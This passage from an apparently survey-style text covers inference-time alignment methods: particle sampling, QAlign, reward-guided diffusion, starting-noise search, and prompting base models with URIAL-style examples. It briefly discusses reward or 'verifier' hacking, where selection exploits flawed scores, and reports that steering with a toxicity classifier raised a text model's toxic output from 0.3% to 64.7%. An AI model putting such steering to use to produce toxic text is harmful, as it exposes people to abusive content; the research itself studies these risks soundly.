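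### When the particles collapse

When the reward weight λ is large, one particle can take nearly all the weight. Four particles with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0 have an effective sample size of 3.6 at λ = 1, but only 1.3 at λ = 5, where the best particle holds 87% of the weight. Resampling then fills the set mostly with copies of that particle.

Collapse can happen even with equal weights. If the program resamples four particles at random, any two new particles have a one in four chance of being copies of the same old one. After 30 rounds, all four almost certainly share a single ancestor, and so the same opening. Using more particles slows collapse but takes more computation, since the model has to extend every particle.

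Better twists help, but they are hard to learn. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026), which applies sequential Monte Carlo to reasoning, also has to replace the ideal twist with a learned approximation. A deeper difficulty, according to *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), is that most unfinished outputs in long generations carry little information about their eventual reward. That paper covers both language models and image generators, where particle methods are also used.

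### Rewriting one answer many times

Markov chain methods avoid scoring unfinished text. They start with one complete answer and change it repeatedly, so that over time the answers they visit follow the target distribution. Energy-based decoding works this way, as does Faria and Smith's QAlign. Both replace everything after a random point with a new ending from the reference model, a step that QAlign takes from *QUEST* (2024), a method for machine translation. QAlign's acceptance rule also takes account of length. It accepts the new answer with probability

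min(1, e^(λ (r_new − r_old)) × length_old / length_new)

The length factor corrects for the choice of cutting point, since any particular cut is less likely in a longer answer. With λ = 2, the program replaces a 200-token answer that scores 1.0 with a 250-token answer that scores 0.8 with a probability of 54%, which is 0.67 for the difference in scores times 0.8 for the difference in length. If the program rejects the new answer, it counts the old one again.

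QAlign returns the most common final answer among all those it visited. For open-ended tasks, it returns the answer that shares the most words, on average, with the others. The reward model therefore affects which answers are visited but is not used to choose among them. The method only needs the language model to continue a given text, so it could run on a closed model whose interface allows this, although Faria and Smith tested it only on open models.

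Their main test used an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had been instruction-tuned but not trained on preferences. They compared QAlign with best-of-n, majority voting and weighted voting, which weights each answer's vote by e^(λ × reward). They also took a majority vote among answers from the developers' own DPO version of the model, trained on 271,000 preference pairs. Every method used 1,024 answers per question. The figures are percentages of correct answers or, for IFEval, of instructions followed.

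| Method | Average | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAlign | 67.1 | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 |
| DPO model, majority vote | 65.6 | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| Majority vote | 62.3 | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 |
| Weighted vote | 59.2 | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| Best-of-n | 53.5 | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 |

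QAlign beat best-of-n by 13.6 points on average, but voting accounts for much of the gap. A plain majority vote, which ignores the reward model, beat best-of-n by 8.8 points. Weighted voting is a better comparison because it targets the same distribution as QAlign and also ends in a vote. QAlign beat it by 7.9 points. Weighted voting draws its answers independently from the reference model, so when good answers are rare, a few answers get most of the weight.

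The lead over DPO is less convincing. The DPO model was slightly ahead on three of the five tests, and without TruthfulQA the averages are 70.9 for QAlign and 70.7 for DPO. Still, QAlign matched preference training on most of these tests without changing the model's weights. But four of the five tests use questions with a single correct answer, which suits voting, and few operators would generate 1,024 answers to an ordinary question.

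In a second test, Faria and Smith trained a reward model for maths and generated up to 4,096 solutions per problem with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On GSM8K, best-of-n had a lower error rate than QAlign at first, but as the number of solutions grew, its error rate began to rise while QAlign's kept falling. On a version of the problems with changed numbers and irrelevant additions, the reward model was less reliable, and QAlign only matched majority voting.

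QAlign's main weakness is slow mixing, meaning that successive answers are too similar. If the first tenth of an answer determines its approach, only one cut in ten can change the approach. Faria and Smith chose λ so that the program accepted about half of its proposals, which would allow only about 50 such changes in 1,024 steps. The steps must also run one after another, whereas best-of-n can generate all its answers at once.

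### Adjusting the model's internal numbers

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) applies importance sampling to the pre-logits, the internal numbers from which a model computes its logits. The method adds random noise to the pre-logits at every position, generates 32 answers with different noise, and scores them. It averages the noise, giving more weight to noise that led to high rewards, and centres the next round of noise on that average. In total, 32 rounds produce 1,024 answers.

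The method uses the mathematics of the reward-weighted distribution, but in practice it is a search, because it returns the highest-scoring answer it has seen. With a single round and a very large λ, it reduces to best-of-n over noisy answers. Its average reward was higher than that of best-of-1,024 in 11 of 12 combinations of model, reward model and dataset. The results were closer when GPT-4 judged the answers. Averaged over the 12 combinations, it preferred the new method 43% of the time and best-of-n 38%, and the rest were ties. The method requires access to the model's internals, and its rounds have to run one after another.

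### Accepting or rejecting each step

Rejection sampling can draw from the target exactly, by proposing an output and accepting it with a probability that rises with its reward. Doing this at every step of generation avoids discarding whole answers. If v is the logarithm of G for the text so far and B is the highest value v can take, the program accepts a proposed step with probability e^(v − B). But B may be far above the usual values of v. With B = 3 and a typical v of 0, the program accepts about 5% of proposals.

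*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces B with a learned ceiling that depends on the current state. Values of v exceed this ceiling only with a small probability δ, which the operator chooses. The ceilings are learned using the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a random quantity exceeds a threshold. With a ceiling of 0.5, the same proposal has a 61% chance of acceptance. This slightly distorts the sampling, because the program always accepts steps above the ceiling. A step with a v of 1.5 should be 2.7 times as likely to pass as one with a v of 0.5, but both always pass. Madhow and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that shrinks with δ and adds up over the steps.

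Best-of-n generates at least two samples, so it at least doubles the compute needed for generation, whereas this method can use a smaller multiple. In a two-dimensional toy problem, it matched best-of-n with a seventh of the queries to the model. On LLaDA, a language model that fills in an answer over several steps instead of writing from left to right, it needed 20–40% fewer queries for comparable results on a fixed prompt. The theory also covers ordinary language models.

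The guarantee depends on accurate estimates of v. The bound multiplies the error in those estimates by e^(2B)/2, where B grows in proportion to λ. For rewards between −1 and 1, the multiplier is 3.7 at λ = 1 and about 200 at λ = 3, so the bound is of little use when the reward is weighted heavily.

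## Guidance and selection in image generation

Image generation is the best evidence that control at inference time can be routine. *RadAG* (2026) describes classifier-free guidance as the dominant approach to guiding image models, and common software applies it by default.

Most of these image generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in steps. To train one, developers add random noise to real images and teach a network to predict the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of it using the network's prediction, and repeats this until a clean image remains, often after 30 to 250 steps. A partly denoised image x is a mixture, α × image + σ × noise, in which σ falls towards zero. If ε(x) is the predicted noise, the program can estimate the finished image at any step:

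estimated image = (x − σ · ε(x)) / α

### Guidance with and without a classifier

Lowering the temperature, the simplest control in text generation, has no good equivalent here. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, found that obvious substitutes, such as adding less noise between steps, gave blurry images. Their alternative was classifier guidance. They trained a classifier to recognise what a noisy image shows, such as a breed of dog, and used its gradient to adjust the predicted noise:

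ε_guided = ε(x, c) − w · σ · ∇ log p(c | x)

Here c is the requested class, p(c | x) is the classifier's confidence in it, and w is the guidance weight. The gradient shows how to change each pixel to make the classifier more confident, and every denoising step moves slightly in that direction. The images then come approximately from a distribution proportional to

p(x | c) · p(c | x)^w

which is a reward-weighted distribution whose reward is the logarithm of the classifier's confidence, with w in the role of λ.

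Raising w reduces variety. Suppose a model asked for a malamute gives a clear portrait 50% of the time, a distant dog 30% and a half-hidden dog 20%. Suppose also that the classifier's confidence in these images is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively.

| Guidance weight w | Clear portrait | Distant dog | Half-hidden dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 3 | 84% | 15% | 1% |
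| 6.5 | 96% | 4% | 0.03% |

Dhariwal and Nichol wanted diffusion models to be able to trade variety for quality, which they thought was part of the reason GANs, the leading image generators at the time, outperformed them. On 128 × 128 images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, they reached an FID (a measure of how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, where lower is better) of 2.97. With guidance, 25 steps were enough to match a leading GAN.

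Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, raised two objections to classifier guidance. The classifier must work on noisy images, so developers usually cannot use an existing one. Following a classifier's gradient also resembles an adversarial attack, and since the standard quality measures rely on image classifiers, guided images might score well partly by fooling them. Dhariwal and Nichol had reported that they could raise the gradient's strength tenfold without producing adversarial examples, but Ho and Salimans removed the classifier.

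They trained one network both with and without the class label, by dropping the label at random during training. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), so the difference between the network's two predictions can replace the classifier's gradient:

ε_guided = (1 + w) · ε(x, c) − w · ε(x)

If the network predicts noise of 0.4 for some pixel with the label and 0.5 without it, the program uses 0.3 at w = 1 and −0.25 at w = 6.5. Expert and anti-expert language models use the same arithmetic, but here a single network fills both roles. Many programs instead specify a guidance scale s, which *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) defines so that s = 1 + w. The common default for Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, is s = 7.5, or w = 6.5.

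*Generative Models* (2026) reports that classifier-free guidance gives much better images than classifier guidance. Its explanation is that a classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the label right, whereas a model of the images themselves has to account for everything in them.

This success only partly supports the advocates' claim. Developers have to prepare for classifier-free guidance during training, and the model has to make two predictions per step instead of one. The technique also only makes an image fit its caption more closely, so other goals, such as images that people find attractive, need a different signal.

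An operator can also guide a model away from a description. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) does this for offensive and threatening images by shifting each denoising step away from the network's prediction for a text that describes such content. The paper found that Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images from a huge web collection, produced a significant amount of inappropriate material, and it introduced a set of prompts for measuring the problem. It reports that the method suppresses such images, but calls it only a "possible mitigation strategy" and stresses the need for more careful selection of training data.

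### Scoring an unfinished image

Reward guidance steers image generation with a reward model instead of a caption. The exact rule for choosing the next token also applies to denoising steps because, as Madhow and colleagues explain, adding a token and removing noise are both steps in a chain that ends in a finished output.

The tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to approximate this rule, including gradients, beam search and tree search, and covers how to combine these methods with fine-tuning. The most common shortcut is to estimate the finished image with the formula above and give the estimate to an ordinary reward model. One advantage over scoring a fragment of text is that the estimate covers the whole image. But the estimate is an average of everything the noisy image could become. If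 a dog might end up facing left or right, the average is a blur of both, and the reward model was probably trained on sharp images. The problem shrinks as the noise disappears.

Once the program has a score, it can push the image along the reward model's gradient, or it can generate several images in parallel, resampling them by score along the way, as in sequential Monte Carlo. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using classifier-free guidance throughout. The reward is ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and GenEval tests whether an image matches its prompt.

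| Method | GenEval | ImageReward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward guidance | 0.44 | 0.187 | 2.4 s |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.668 | 20 s |
| Resampling, 4 images | 0.54 | 0.898 | 8.1 s |
| Gradient and resampling, 4 images | 0.56 | 1.290 | 55 s |

The gradient more than tripled the reward but barely improved how well images matched their prompts, and it took over eight times as long as plain generation. It also requires a differentiable reward, which rules out many useful checks. *RadAG* aims to reduce the time. It uses the reward's gradient to alter the network's attention, the mechanism that controls which parts of the input influence each other, so that the network's prediction gets worse. It then moves away from this worse prediction, much as classifier-free guidance moves away from the prediction made without a caption. On models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, *RadAG* reports a better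 balance of reward and time than existing guidance methods.

### Steering compared with fine-tuning

The resampling method in the table is Feynman–Kac steering. Singhal and colleagues developed four images at a time over 100 steps and resampled every 20 steps. One way to weight the images is by how much their estimated reward has risen:

weight = e^(λ (new reward − old reward))

With λ set to 10, an image whose estimated reward rises from 0.3 to 0.5 has a weight of 7.4, and an unchanged one has a weight of 1. This rule can favor mediocre images over good ones. ImageReward scores run from about −2 to 2, so an image that reaches 2 early cannot rise further, while a mediocre one that climbs from −1 to 0 gets a weight of about 22,000. Weighting by the highest reward so far avoids this problem and gave better GenEval scores in the paper's tests, but the surviving images were less varied.

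With only four images and λ = 10, the method is closer to a search than to faithful sampling from the reward-weighted distribution, especially since the main results are for the highest-scoring image of the four. Singhal and colleagues compared it with models that other researchers had fine-tuned. The last column shows scores from HPS, a second model of human preferences that was not used for steering.

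| Model and method | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.187 | 0.245 |
| Trained with DPO | 0.467 | 0.343 | 0.255 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.524 | 0.737 | 0.265 |
| Steered, 4 images | 0.546 | 0.898 | 0.263 |
| Trained with DPO and steered | 0.575 | 0.885 | 0.276 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.557 | 0.871 | 0.289 |
| Trained with DPO | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.296 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.635 | 1.236 | 0.296 |
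| Steered, 4 images | 0.649 | 1.298 | 0.302 |
| Trained with DPO and steered | 0.676 | 1.198 | 0.317 |

Steering beat training on every measure for both models, but the comparison favours steering in two ways. The steered models made four images per prompt while the trained ones made one, and steering targeted ImageReward. On HPS, the trained version of Stable Diffusion XL matched best-of-4 with a single image. The trained models were also not very strong baselines. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning scored slightly below the untrained model on GenEval.

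Across the four models that Singhal and colleagues steered, choosing the best of four images achieved between 77% and 97% of the GenEval gain from steering. For both models in the table, combining training with steering gave the highest GenEval and HPS scores, which suggests that the two methods complement each other.

Steering also helped a small model compete with a larger one. Steered Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.629 on GenEval and took 9.1 seconds, while Stable Diffusion XL, with 2.6 billion, scored 0.557 and took 11.5 seconds. The larger model scored higher on HPS, at 0.289 to 0.268.

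### Searching for a better starting noise

Many samplers add no randomness after the first step, so the starting noise determines the image. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) observed that additional denoising steps soon stop helping, and used the computation to search for better noise instead. Their simplest method, random search, is best-of-n over starting noises. They also tried a local search, which repeatedly tests small changes to the current best noise, and a search that branches partway through denoising.

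One study tested random search on FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, with enough computation for 96 candidates per prompt. It chose among them using a predictor of visual appeal (Aesthetic), a measure of how well an image matches its text (CLIPScore), ImageReward, or an average of the three rankings. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then graded the chosen images out of 100.

| Score used for selection | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
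|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average of the three rankings | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Search used 96 times the computation for a gain of about four points, but it can take much less computation when the model is small. PixArt-Σ, a much smaller model than FLUX, used search to match it on CLIPScore and ImageReward and to beat it on Gemini's grade, 85.62 to 84.29, with about 9% of the computation FLUX needs for one image. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of computation are approximate. They also found that search does little for a small model that starts too far behind the larger one.

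Search also improved a version of Stable Diffusion XL that other researchers had already trained with DPO. DPO training raised the model's score on PickScore, another preference model, from 22.39 to 22.54, and search raised it to 23.54. The larger gain from search is not surprising, because PickScore was one of the measures that guided it.

### Over-optimised rewards

The table also shows that selection can exploit a flawed score. Images chosen for visual appeal matched their prompts less well, and those chosen for CLIPScore were less attractive. On T2I-CompBench, a test of colours, shapes and object relationships, selecting for appeal lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". On ImageNet, selecting the images a classifier was most confident about reduced variety as the search grew. *MIRA* (2025) addresses the same problem, reward hacking,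 in inference-time methods for text-to-image models.

One remedy is to combine several scores, so that an image has to do well on all of them. This gave the best grade in the table, but on T2I-CompBench the average of the three rankings did worse than ImageReward alone because it included the appeal score, which has little to do with following a prompt. Another remedy is local search, which stays close to its starting point and so is less likely to find images that exploit the score. It preserved more variety on ImageNet, but on FLUX the local methods got lower grades (87.25 and 86.84) than random search (88.18).

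Ma and colleagues argue that over-optimisation is milder for search than for training because search only selects images that the unchanged model can already produce. In their tests, optimising for one score lowered another by about 2%. They contrast this with Clark and colleagues' finding that long fine-tuning on similar rewards can make a model produce only one kind of high-scoring image. The argument is plausible for random search but weaker for gradient guidance, which can produce images that the model would not have generated on its own.

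A better reward model would help both guidance and selection. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how one reward model can select finished images, supply gradients during denoising, or serve as the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the benefit of extra computation in diffusion models depends on the quality of the evaluator.

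### Video

Selection is harder to justify for video, where each candidate takes much more computation. *Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling* (2026) argues that most methods discard low-ranked videos that may still contain useful motion or structure, and that good rewards are harder to build for video because its quality is subjective. *LatSearch* (2026) tries to save some of the computation by using a reward model to score partly denoised videos at any step, then resampling or dropping candidates before finishing them.

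*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) attributes unstable training and reward exploitation in video models to single-number rewards, and instead uses feedback from an existing vision-language model. It scored 55.38 on VBench-2.0, a test of video quality, which is 2.39 points above the untuned model. The best competing training method gained only 0.56 points. According to *VIGOR* (2026), work on keeping scenes geometrically consistent has nevertheless turned to training with DPO.

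### Diffusion models that write text

Some language models also work by diffusion. They start with an answer in which every token is hidden and fill in the tokens they are most confident about first. To guide such a model, the program quickly completes the unfinished answer, scores it with a reward model, and uses the gradient of the score to adjust the logits. Doing this for every token is slow because each token requires a full run of the language model and a forward and backward run of the reward model.

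Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) found in *FastGuide* that the program can compute the reward adjustment once and reuse it for several tokens with little loss. Reusing the language model's own logits does much more harm, because tokens chosen at the same time may not fit together. Guidance raised the share of prompts with at least one clashing pair from 58% to 90%. In one geometry problem, a guided model that filled in several tokens at once wrote 5² where 8² belonged and got the wrong answer, although it had solved the problem without guidance.

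FastGuide therefore picks eight positions at a time, computes the reward adjustment once, and fills the positions one by one, partially updating the logits after each token. It leaves a position for a later round if the model's confidence in the token is below 50%. Thaker and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, with three sets of prompts. It was 2.8 to 4.4 times faster than guiding every token separately. Each method generated four answers and kept the one with the highest reward, and a separate AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The following figures are averages over the six combinations of model and prompt set.

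| Method | Reward | Judge's score | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, no guidance | 2.96 | 4.03 | 7.9 |
| Guidance for every token | 3.78 | 4.10 | 29.6 |
| FastGuide | 3.32 | 4.03 | 7.9 |

FastGuide took as long as best-of-4 and earned a higher reward, but the judge rated the two equally, so FastGuide's advantage was limited to the score it optimised. Guiding every token improved the judge's score in all six cases, by 0.03 to 0.09 points, but used nearly four times as much compute.

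Steering can also make rare outputs common. Singhal and colleagues used a toxicity classifier as the reward for a text diffusion model that wrote toxic text 0.3% of the time. With eight parallel answers, Feynman–Kac steering raised that share to 64.7%, more than best-of-n achieved. They meant the method to help developers find and study a model's dangerous outputs, but someone who wanted such text could also use it.

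## Aligning an untuned model with instructions and examples

Guidance and selection usually need a reward model or a second language model, but prompting needs neither. Its advocates claim that with the right prompt, a base model, which has learned only to predict text, can answer about as well as a model tuned on instructions and human preferences. They argue that tuning mostly changes a model's style, which a few examples can also convey.

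A base model that receives a question may repeat it, add similar questions or give a muddled answer, since a web page with a question on it can continue in any of these ways. A good answer becomes more likely if the prompt reads like a transcript of a conversation with a good assistant. Askell and colleagues (2021), researchers at Anthropic, wrote such a prompt from example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless, and it became known as the HHH prompt. A year later, Bai and colleagues used a prompt of 14 examples, about 7,000 tokens long, in one step of a training process. They trained the model to answer without the prompt as it would with it, a technique called context distillation.

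### Where tuned and untuned models differ

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its abilities while learning to predict text, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, and it won a high share of comparisons with ChatGPT. This was only indirect evidence that prompting can align a model, because the tuning still changed the weights.

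Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 questions with greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the base version the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat version had chosen.

| Base model's ranking of the chat model's token | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| First | 77.7% |
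| Second or third | 14.5% |
| Fourth or lower | 7.8% |

The tokens in the last row were mostly words such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember", along with the wording of refusals and safety warnings. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choice matched the chat model's for the name "Chihuahua" and for most of the facts about the dog. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less later. Two other pairs of models, tuned on example answers alone, gave similar results.

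In this analysis, the base model always receives the chat model's own words up to that point, so the analysis shows that a base model can continue a good answer, but not whether it would start one. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and a different choice at any of them could change the rest of the answer. Some of these tokens also affect more than style, such as a first token of "Sorry" or "Sure" in response to a dangerous request.

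### A fixed prompt with three examples

Lin and colleagues then tested whether a prompt could supply the missing style. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens ahead of every question. These tokens contain a general instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three questions with carefully written answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open by engaging with the question, often continue with a numbered list, and end with a short summary. In the last answer, the assistant refuses to help with torture, comforts the user and suggests better ways to deal with the theft. Because the prompt never changes, the operator can store and reuse the model's calculations for it.

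To evaluate the method, Lin and colleagues assembled just-eval-instruct, a set of 800 ordinary instructions and 200 that test whether a model avoids harm. OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, simple question template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
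| Llama 2 7B with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B with URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct version | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B with URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

Examples in a plain style, without the instruction, raised Llama 2 7B's average only to 3.18. Lin and colleagues concluded that when the base model is strong, tuning may matter less than people had believed. They still expected coding, mathematics and agents that act on a user's behalf to require tuning.

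The scoring somewhat favours the method, because clarity, depth and engagement depend largely on presentation, which is what the examples demonstrate. But people agreed with the AI judges in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons, so the preference for this style is not limited to the judges.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, took URIAL's prompt apart. They separated the examples from the instruction and from the formatting, meaning the headings that mark where a question or an answer begins. They then ran Llama 2 with different combinations on 200 questions, half of them about safety. The following are average scores out of 5:

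| Contents of the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.91 | 2.12 |
| Formatting | 2.60 | 2.98 |
| Formatting and instruction | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Examples | 4.28 | 4.73 |
| Formatting, instruction and examples | 4.19 | 4.83 |

The examples account for most of the improvement. With them, even the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter model did without them. The best examples depended on the model. Replacing the answers in URIAL's examples with GPT-4's lowered the scores of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models but raised the largest model's score in almost every configuration.

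Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested what a model learns from the examples. GPT-4 scored answers to the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench from 1 to 10. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.52 without examples and 6.99 with URIAL's three. It scored 6.94 with only the answers from those examples, 5.90 with only the questions, and 4.13 when the answers came from unrelated kinds of task. The model seems to learn mainly what a good answer looks like, which fits the claim about style. Including the questions matters more in a longer prompt. With six examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 with the questions and 6.98 without them.

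Sampling settings also contributed to the original results. Lin and colleagues had used a temperature of zero and a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. With these settings and no examples, Mistral scored within half a point of its result with URIAL. The instruct version was much less sensitive to temperature and top-p, so one benefit of tuning is that the model answers well even at a high temperature.

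### Single questions and follow-ups

Zhao and colleagues compared nine base models prompted with URIAL against their official tuned versions. The tuned version had the higher average over the two turns in all nine pairs, with a mean lead of 0.8 points on the first answer and 2.0 on the follow-up. Five of the pairs appear below.

| Model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
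|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the tuned model on first answers only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had also tested. Results for the newer models do not support the idea that a strong base model makes tuning less important. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model's score on first answers barely changed, while the tuned model's rose by 1.6 points. Meta may have become better at tuning, but the gap is larger either way for an operator choosing between the two methods.

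Zhao and colleagues also added examples drawn at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers. Scores on first answers rose over the first 10 to 30 examples and then levelled off, although the models had room for many more. Choosing the examples carefully worked better. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, then searched only among the higher-scoring ones for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61 with one added example and to 7.81 with three, still short of the tuned model's 8.27. The search picked the examples that did best on MT-Bench itself, which inflates these scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test, the same prompts brought smaller and less consistent gains.

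Follow-up answers got worse with more examples, and eventually became worse than those of the base model with no prompt. Each example had only one question and one answer, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models copied this pattern instead of adapting to a longer conversation. Extending URIAL's examples to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples, with a label separating them from the rest, raised it to 6.71, but the tuned model scored 7.73. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the best two-turn prompt scored 6.31 and the tuned model scored 7.21.

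Developers' tuning draws on far more data than any prompt can hold, so Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same examples they put in the prompts. Prompting and fine-tuning were about equal on first answers for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed about 2,000 to catch up. Fine-tuning was better on follow-ups in every comparison, even though its examples also had only one turn. Someone with a few dozen good examples and no need for long conversations therefore loses little by prompting instead of fine-tuning.

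Huang and colleagues tested other abilities, comparing Llama 2 70B using URIAL's prompt with the chat version. Each test has its own scale.

| Test | Base, question only | Base with URIAL's prompt | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 42.2 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| Tool use (T-Eval) | Not tested | 46.9 | 41.3 |
| Two-turn dialogue (MT-Bench) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 30.9 | 31.1 | 45.5 |

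The prompt interfered with factual recall less than tuning did, but the unprompted base model scored highest, partly because the test checks only the first sentence and ignores any rambling that follows. The tool-use result covers only 100 samples, and the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model was slightly ahead. On instructions that a program can check, such as a required length, the prompt barely helped, and the smallest chat model beat the largest prompted model by 10 points.

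### Refusing harmful requests

A base model without a prompt scores only around 1.5 out of 5 for safety on these measures. Examples raise this score a great deal, but pushing it close to 5 tends to reduce helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues expanded URIAL from three examples to eight, one of them about safety, Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97 while its helpfulness fell from 4.22 to 4.08. Huang and colleagues saw the same trade-off in the 7-billion-parameter model, but not the 70-billion-parameter one, when they added the instruction to the examples. The smaller model's safety rose from 4.17 to 5.00 and its helpfulness fell from 4.36 to 4.25. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety.

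Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, tried to manage this trade-off by choosing examples systematically. They measured how much each candidate example changed an AI judge's scores for a base model's answers. The most useful ones for ordinary questions had long answers, a friendly tone, or a structure of introduction, numbered steps and summary. The best for safety refused and then offered legitimate help. Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the top 20 examples of each kind in these styles, and searched for good sets of three. They compared the resulting prompts on the base version of Mistral 7B v0.1 with its instruct version:

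| Model and examples | just-eval-instruct (out of 5) | AlpacaEval (out of 5) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, three factual | 4.55 | 4.56 | 6.74 |
| Base, two factual and one safety, same style | 4.55 | 4.52 | 6.43 |
| Base, two factual and one refusal | 4.60 | 4.47 | 6.52 |
| Instruct version | 4.03 | 4.09 | 6.59 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that a base model can outperform its instruct version on all three tests. Only the prompt with three factual examples does so, and it handles harmful requests worst, scoring 4.13 on safety compared with 4.89 for the prompt that includes a refusal. Its lead on MT-Bench is only 0.15 points, which may depend on the judge, since Zhao and colleagues gave the same instruct model 6.85 using a different one. The instruct model was also a weak baseline. Hua and colleagues suggest that it may not have had dedicated alignment tuning, and in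 the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the instruct version of Mistral 7B v0.2 beat its prompted base model by 1.4 points.

The newest base model in these comparisons is Llama 3.1, from 2024, and even *RIDE* used models from 2023 and 2024. Examples conveyed style better than they conveyed multi-turn skill across several model families, but the size of the gaps could be quite different for models released in 2025 and 2026.

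### Better candidates for best-of-n

Examples can also improve the answers that best-of-n chooses among. If 1% of a model's answers to a question are good, 16 draws have a 15% chance of including a good one. If adding examples to the prompt raises that share to 10%, the chance is 81%.

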